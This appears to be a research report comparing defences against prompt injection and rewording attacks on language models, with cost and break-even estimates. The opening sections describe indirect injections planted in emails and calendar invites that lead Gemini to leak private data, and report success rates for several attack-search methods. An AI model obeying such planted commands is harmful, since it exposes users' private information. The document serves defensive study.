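In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of defence on Google's own models. In their scenario, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar invitation in which an attacker has planted a command. The attack succeeds if Gemini sends out private information from the conversation, such as a passport number. The attacker doesn't know the information in advance, so the same command has to work across many conversations.

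The researchers first added inference-time defences to Gemini 2.0. Paraphrasing the retrieved text, marking it as untrusted, and giving the model examples of attacks each helped only a little, even against fixed attacks. The best defence that altered the prompt was a warning, placed after the retrieved text, not to reveal the user's private information.

Shi and colleagues then repeated the search for attacks with each defence in place. These adaptive attacks did at least as well as the fixed ones in 16 of 24 combinations of defence and search method. They did worse in the other eight, probably because the defended model gave the search too little guidance. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend testing defences against both kinds of attack.

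For Gemini 2.5, Google added adversarial fine-tuning. The training data paired thousands of successful attacks with safe responses. To get these responses, the researchers ran the model with the warning in place and kept the responses in which it ignored the planted command. The fine-tuning taught the model to ignore such commands even without the warning.

On a stored set of attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Attacks newly developed against Gemini 2.5 succeeded far more often. In the table, the first two search methods produce fluent text, and the third adds strings of random tokens. The training covered the email tool but not the calendar tool.

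| Tool and search method | Gemini 2.0 (% success) | Gemini 2.5 (% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 |
| Email, Actor Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 |
| Calendar, TAP | 100 | 94.6 |
| Calendar, Actor Critic | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6 | 0 |

Random strings almost stopped working, but fluent commands, which are much closer to paraphrases, still often succeeded. Shi and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.5's greater ability may have offset some of the benefit of training, because a model that is better at following instructions can also be better at following an attacker's.

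The warning protected against the strongest calendar attack far better than the training did. The attack succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 with the warning, 94.6% against the fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 without it, and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5 with it. The drop from 10.8% to 6.2% is weak evidence that combining the two defences helps, because the model version also changed and each rate comes from the best single command that a search happened to find.

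The test was also an easy one for the warning, which named the exact harm being measured. No single sentence could name every harmful request that someone might reword. The warning would also get in the way of a user who wanted Gemini to share a passport number, for instance to book a flight.

Shah and colleagues got the opposite ranking on Qwen3-8B. Against fixed prompt injections, both kinds of consistency training left attack success rates of 4% or less on three benchmarks. PromptArmor, an inference-time defence in which a guard model finds the planted command and software deletes it, left rates of 31% to 52%. The PromptArmor figures assume, in its favour, that every attack the guard detected would have failed. In practice, the guard often paraphrased the command instead of quoting it, so the software couldn't find the text to delete.

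PromptArmor would probably have done better with a stronger guard model, since Qwen3-8B had to guard itself. The trained defences were also much weaker against an attacker that could adapt. Given eight attempts per example, an attacker trained against the defended Qwen3-8B succeeded in 59% of cases when the defence was activation-level training and 94% when it was output-level training.

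## What does each defence cost, and when is training cheaper?

Voting over eleven wordings adds ten answers to every query, while fine-tuning adds nothing to a query once it is finished. To compare the two, it helps to count arithmetic operations. When a model reads or writes a token, each of its weights takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. For a model with N weights and D tokens of text (prompt and answer together):

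answering ≈ 2 × N × D

training ≈ 6 × N × D

Training starts with the same calculation as answering, then works backwards through the network. The backward pass takes about 2ND to find how the loss depends on the hidden states and another 2ND to find how it depends on the weights. He et al. use these approximations to estimate the compute needed for adversarial training. The inner search for a perturbation doesn't need the gradient for the weights, so they estimate at most 4ND for each of its steps.

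### What each method adds to a query

A model with 8 billion weights uses about 1.1 × 10¹³ operations to answer a 200-token prompt with 500 tokens. The table shows estimates of how much the inference-time defences multiply this figure. The estimates assume that the same model does all the rewriting and judging, that each paraphrase is as long as the original prompt, and that when several runs start with identical text, the model processes that text only once.

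| Method | Tokens processed | Operations (single answer = 1) | Waiting time (single answer = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 700 | 1 | 1 |
| One rewrite, then an answer | 1,100 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 2,000 tokens of reasoning, then an answer | 2,700 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Four drafts, then a choice between them | 4,410 | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| Eleven samples from one wording, then a vote | 5,700 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Two layers of four drafts, then a final answer | 9,100 | 13.0 | 3.0 |
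| Eleven wordings, then a vote | 9,900 | 14.1 | 1.4 |

Waiting time here means the number of tokens the model must write one after another. Reading is much faster because the model can process all the tokens of a prompt at once. The model can answer different wordings in parallel, so a vote over eleven wordings uses 14 times the operations but takes only 1.4 times as long, with the extra delay coming from writing the paraphrases. Reasoning can't be split up this way, so although it uses about a quarter of the vote's operations, it makes the user wait more than three times as long.

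Generating answers in parallel saves time only if enough chips are free. On a busy server, the extra answers add to the queue and slow down everyone's queries. Cao and colleagues' token-by-token voting also has to synchronise all the runs.

Voting over k wordings costs about 1.3 × k times as much as a single answer, because the model has to write the paraphrases and read each one separately. Eleven wordings cost as much as 19 samples from the user's own wording, so a fair test of whether different wordings help would compare those two.

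The factor by which reasoning increases computation depends heavily on how long the answer would otherwise be. Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?* reports that on multiple-choice questions, standard models wrote 37.7 tokens on average and reasoning models wrote 543.5 more. That is 15 times as much writing, but only 3.3 times the operations if the prompt has 200 tokens. For general use, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues estimate in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* that a typical query uses 0.31 watt-hours and a long reasoning response uses about 13 times that.

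### The break-even point

A training-time defence costs the same however many queries follow, so with enough queries it becomes the cheaper option:

break-even number of queries = training cost / extra inference cost per query

Suppose a developer trains the 8-billion-weight model with LAP on 30 million tokens, which is 60,000 examples of 500 tokens each, using eight inner steps. The simplest estimate charges each inner step as a full training pass, which makes nine passes with the outer step. The alternative is to answer ten extra wordings of every query, at 700 tokens each:

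training = 9 × 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.30 × 10¹⁹ operations

voting = 10 × 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 700 ≈ 1.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per query

break-even ≈ 116,000 queries

A service with a million queries a day would reach this number in under three hours, while one with a thousand a day would need almost four months. For a researcher who wants to run a few thousand questions, paying for the extra answers is cheaper than training.

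The size of the model cancels out of the calculation, leaving:

break-even = 27 × (training tokens) / (extra tokens per query)

The answer is the same for a model a hundred times larger if the token counts stay the same and one model does all the computation.

This estimate leaves out the work of writing the paraphrases, the extra work that very long prompts require, and any training runs that the developer threw away. It also assumes that every training example goes through the inner loop, whereas LAP sends some through ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

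| Change | Break-even (queries) |
|---|---|
| None | 116,000 |
| Inner steps cost 4ND instead of 6ND | 81,000 |
| Voting includes the cost of writing ten paraphrases | 88,000 |
| Training uses no inner steps, only ordinary fine-tuning | 13,000 |
| The alternative is 2,000 tokens of reasoning | 405,000 |
| The alternative is a single rewrite | 2,000,000 |

The first change is a correction, so 81,000 is the better estimate for LAP. The result depends far more on which alternative training is compared with. A single rewrite takes so little compute that adversarial training breaks even only after two million queries, although rewriting did little to protect chat models.

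A developer could also make voting cheaper by having the system answer two wordings first and the other nine only if those two answers disagree. If they disagree on 20% of queries, the average query needs 2.8 extra answers instead of ten, and the break-even point rises to about 413,000. However, queries that need all eleven answers would take longer, and the system would miss cases where both of the first two wordings lead to the same mistake.

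He and colleagues estimate that LAT on Llama-3.1-8B takes 167 trillion operations for each 512-token example, nearly seven times as many as ordinary fine-tuning, and that the inner loop's eight steps account for about two-thirds of them. Perturbing the token vectors instead takes slightly more, at 185 trillion, because backpropagation has to run through every layer rather than stop at the perturbed one. Their version of R2D2, which searches for attack strings made of real tokens, takes 3,750 trillion. At that rate, training would break even after almost two million queries.

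Fu and Barez trained with LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation. This fits the formula, because skipping the gradient for the frozen weights cuts 6ND to about 4ND. But LoRA reduces computation by a smaller proportion in adversarial training, because the inner loop accounts for most of the computation. With eight inner steps at 4ND each, LoRA cuts the total only from 38ND to 36ND.

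### From operations to chip time

Operation counts are only a rough guide to time or money. The lower-compute version of LAT from He and colleagues should need 41% fewer operations than the standard one on Qwen2.5-3B, but each step took only 13% less time. On Pythia-1.4B, the estimated reduction in operations and the measured reduction in time were both about 32%. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured 46 models and found that differences in how fully a chip is used can change energy consumption by a factor of three to five.

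This favours training, which usually uses more of a chip's capacity than answering queries does. To estimate ChatGPT's energy use, the research organisation Epoch AI put the top speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 989 trillion operations per second and assumed that the chip reaches about 10% of this when answering queries. At that speed, the ten extra answers would take 1.1 seconds of chip time. If training reached 40%, the whole LAP run would take about nine hours on one chip, and the break-even point in chip time would be 29,000 queries instead of 116,000.

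Failed experiments, however, raise the break-even point. Epoch AI found that final training runs used less than a quarter of the research computing at each of three AI companies. Those figures are for training whole models, but fine-tuning also involves trial and error. LAP, for example, requires a developer to choose a layer, a limit on the loss and a share of adversarial examples. If the search for settings takes three times as much computing as the final run, the break-even point rises to about 463,000 queries.

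### Equal cost is not equal protection

Past the break-even point, training is cheaper than voting, but it may not protect users as well. LAP's measured gains were uncertain, and voting lowered one model's average.

A better comparison would use the cost per failure prevented. If voting prevents five times as many failures per query as training does, the two cost the same per failure prevented at 5 × 116,000 = 580,000 queries. Nobody has measured this ratio for a deployed system. Even with a reliable figure, a cheap defence that leaves most failures in place might suit an online shop but may be no use to a hospital.

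### Costs other than computing

Some training methods require more access to the model than others. A company that rents a model through a service that accepts only example questions and answers can fine-tune on paraphrases, but it can't use LAP or LAT, which change the hidden states during training. Standard LAT also needs a lot of memory. On a model with only 3 billion weights, He and colleagues measured a peak of 56 GB, compared with 15 GB for their more efficient version. A trained LoRA defence is easy to install because the added matrices are small and quick to move between machines, as Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* points out.

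Good paraphrases take work to produce. Fu and Barez instructed the commercial model that wrote their 10,000 paraphrases to keep every requirement, number and quotation, and to change the sentence structure substantially. One worked example in the instructions changes "I have this text" to "I possess this text", which few users would write. Checking all 10,000 by hand at one minute each would take 167 hours, which would probably cost more than nine hours on a chip. LAP avoids this cost, which may be its most practical advantage.

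A developer has to repeat the training for each new model. Ordinary paraphrases can be reused, but those found by searching for one model's failures may not suit its successor, because different models fail on different wordings. A service that handles a thousand queries a day and changes models every three months would run about 90,000 queries on each model, fewer than the 116,000 needed for training to break even. A voting system can move to a new model the same day, although someone should still test it on that model.

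Training can also damage abilities unrelated to wording. In Fu and Barez's experiments, LAT lowered Mistral-7b's average on general benchmarks by 1.25 points, and its TruthfulQA score fell most, by nearly three points. Safety training also risks over-refusal. Checking for such damage adds to the work of training. Detecting a one-point change in worst-case win-rate takes 800 to 3,800 requests. With eleven wordings of each request, each model has to produce between 8,800 and 41,800 answers, and a judge model has to score them all.

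### Attack and defence as models grow

Attacks take compute too, and a defence may be worth having if it raises the amount they need by enough. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured the compute used for both attack and defence on models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion weights. Most of the tests used classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam, and all the attacks added a string of tokens to the text, so the results are evidence about adversarial training in general and not about paraphrase.

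Model size alone was an unreliable defence. On film reviews, the main attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

Adversarial training helped models of every size. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 attacks, successful or not, to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. Five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness but more computing in total, because each round took more. In *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, an early version of the work by Howe, Zajac and colleagues, eight rounds on a model with 17.6 million weights produced better robustness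 than four rounds on one with 44.7 million, and used slightly less computing.

The researchers then asked how much computing an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. When the defender doubled the computing spent on adversarial training, the attacker had to increase theirs, but by less than double. To illustrate, suppose the relationship were:

attack computing = constant × (defence computing)^0.5

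If the defender doubled its compute, the attacker would then need only 41% more, and the defender would have to quadruple its compute to double the attacker's. By this measure attackers had the advantage at every model size tested. The advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that for large enough models attacking could eventually take more compute than defending.

However, the defender's cost is the total for training the model, while the attacker's is for a single input. An attacker with a thousand different requests may need a thousand separate attacks, unless one attack works on many of them.

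How well training works also depends on how closely the attack resembles those used in training. When Howe and colleagues moved the attack string from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, the larger models kept most of their robustness. When they moved it to the beginning, no model reliably did. A fluent paraphrase differs even more from a string of tokens at the end, so these curves probably underestimate the compute that the same training would need to defend against rewording. However, the researchers trained on attacks found by searching through tokens, and they note that perturbing hidden states instead would take less compute and might shift the balance towards the defender.

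The operator of a hosted model also has to pay to run inference-time defences on an attacker's queries. If an attacker makes 40 attempts against a system that votes over eleven wordings, the operator has to generate 440 answers instead of 40. Neither training nor a limit on the number of attempts adds this cost.

### Falling prices

The price of running a model is falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At the start of 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna.

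Falling prices lower the bill for an inference-time defence. If one answer costs 1 cent, eleven cost 11 cents. After a 13-fold fall, they cost about 0.08 and 0.85 cents. The defence still costs eleven times as much as going without it, and a company that spends most of its budget on inference will notice that as much as before. Attackers also benefit, since each attempt costs them less.

Falling prices do weaken the case for paying for training in advance. Suppose a service has the same number of queries every quarter, and the price of extra answers falls by 47% each time. Measured in the first quarter's savings, everything that training will ever save adds up to:

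1 + 0.53 + 0.53² + … = 1 / 0.47 ≈ 2.1

Training therefore never pays for itself, however long the company waits, unless the service handles at least 116,000 / 2.1 ≈ 54,000 queries a quarter, or about 600 a day. Roodman and Bye also found that the price of a given score falls more slowly as time passes, by 66% a quarter at first and 32% two years later. At 32%, the sum is 3.1 and training breaks even at about 400 queries a day.

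These savings come from switching to whichever model is cheapest, and a company that has trained a defence into its current model would have to repeat the training after each switch. The price is also for reaching a given benchmark score, not a given level of robustness, so a cheaper model with the same score may be more sensitive to wording than the one it replaces.
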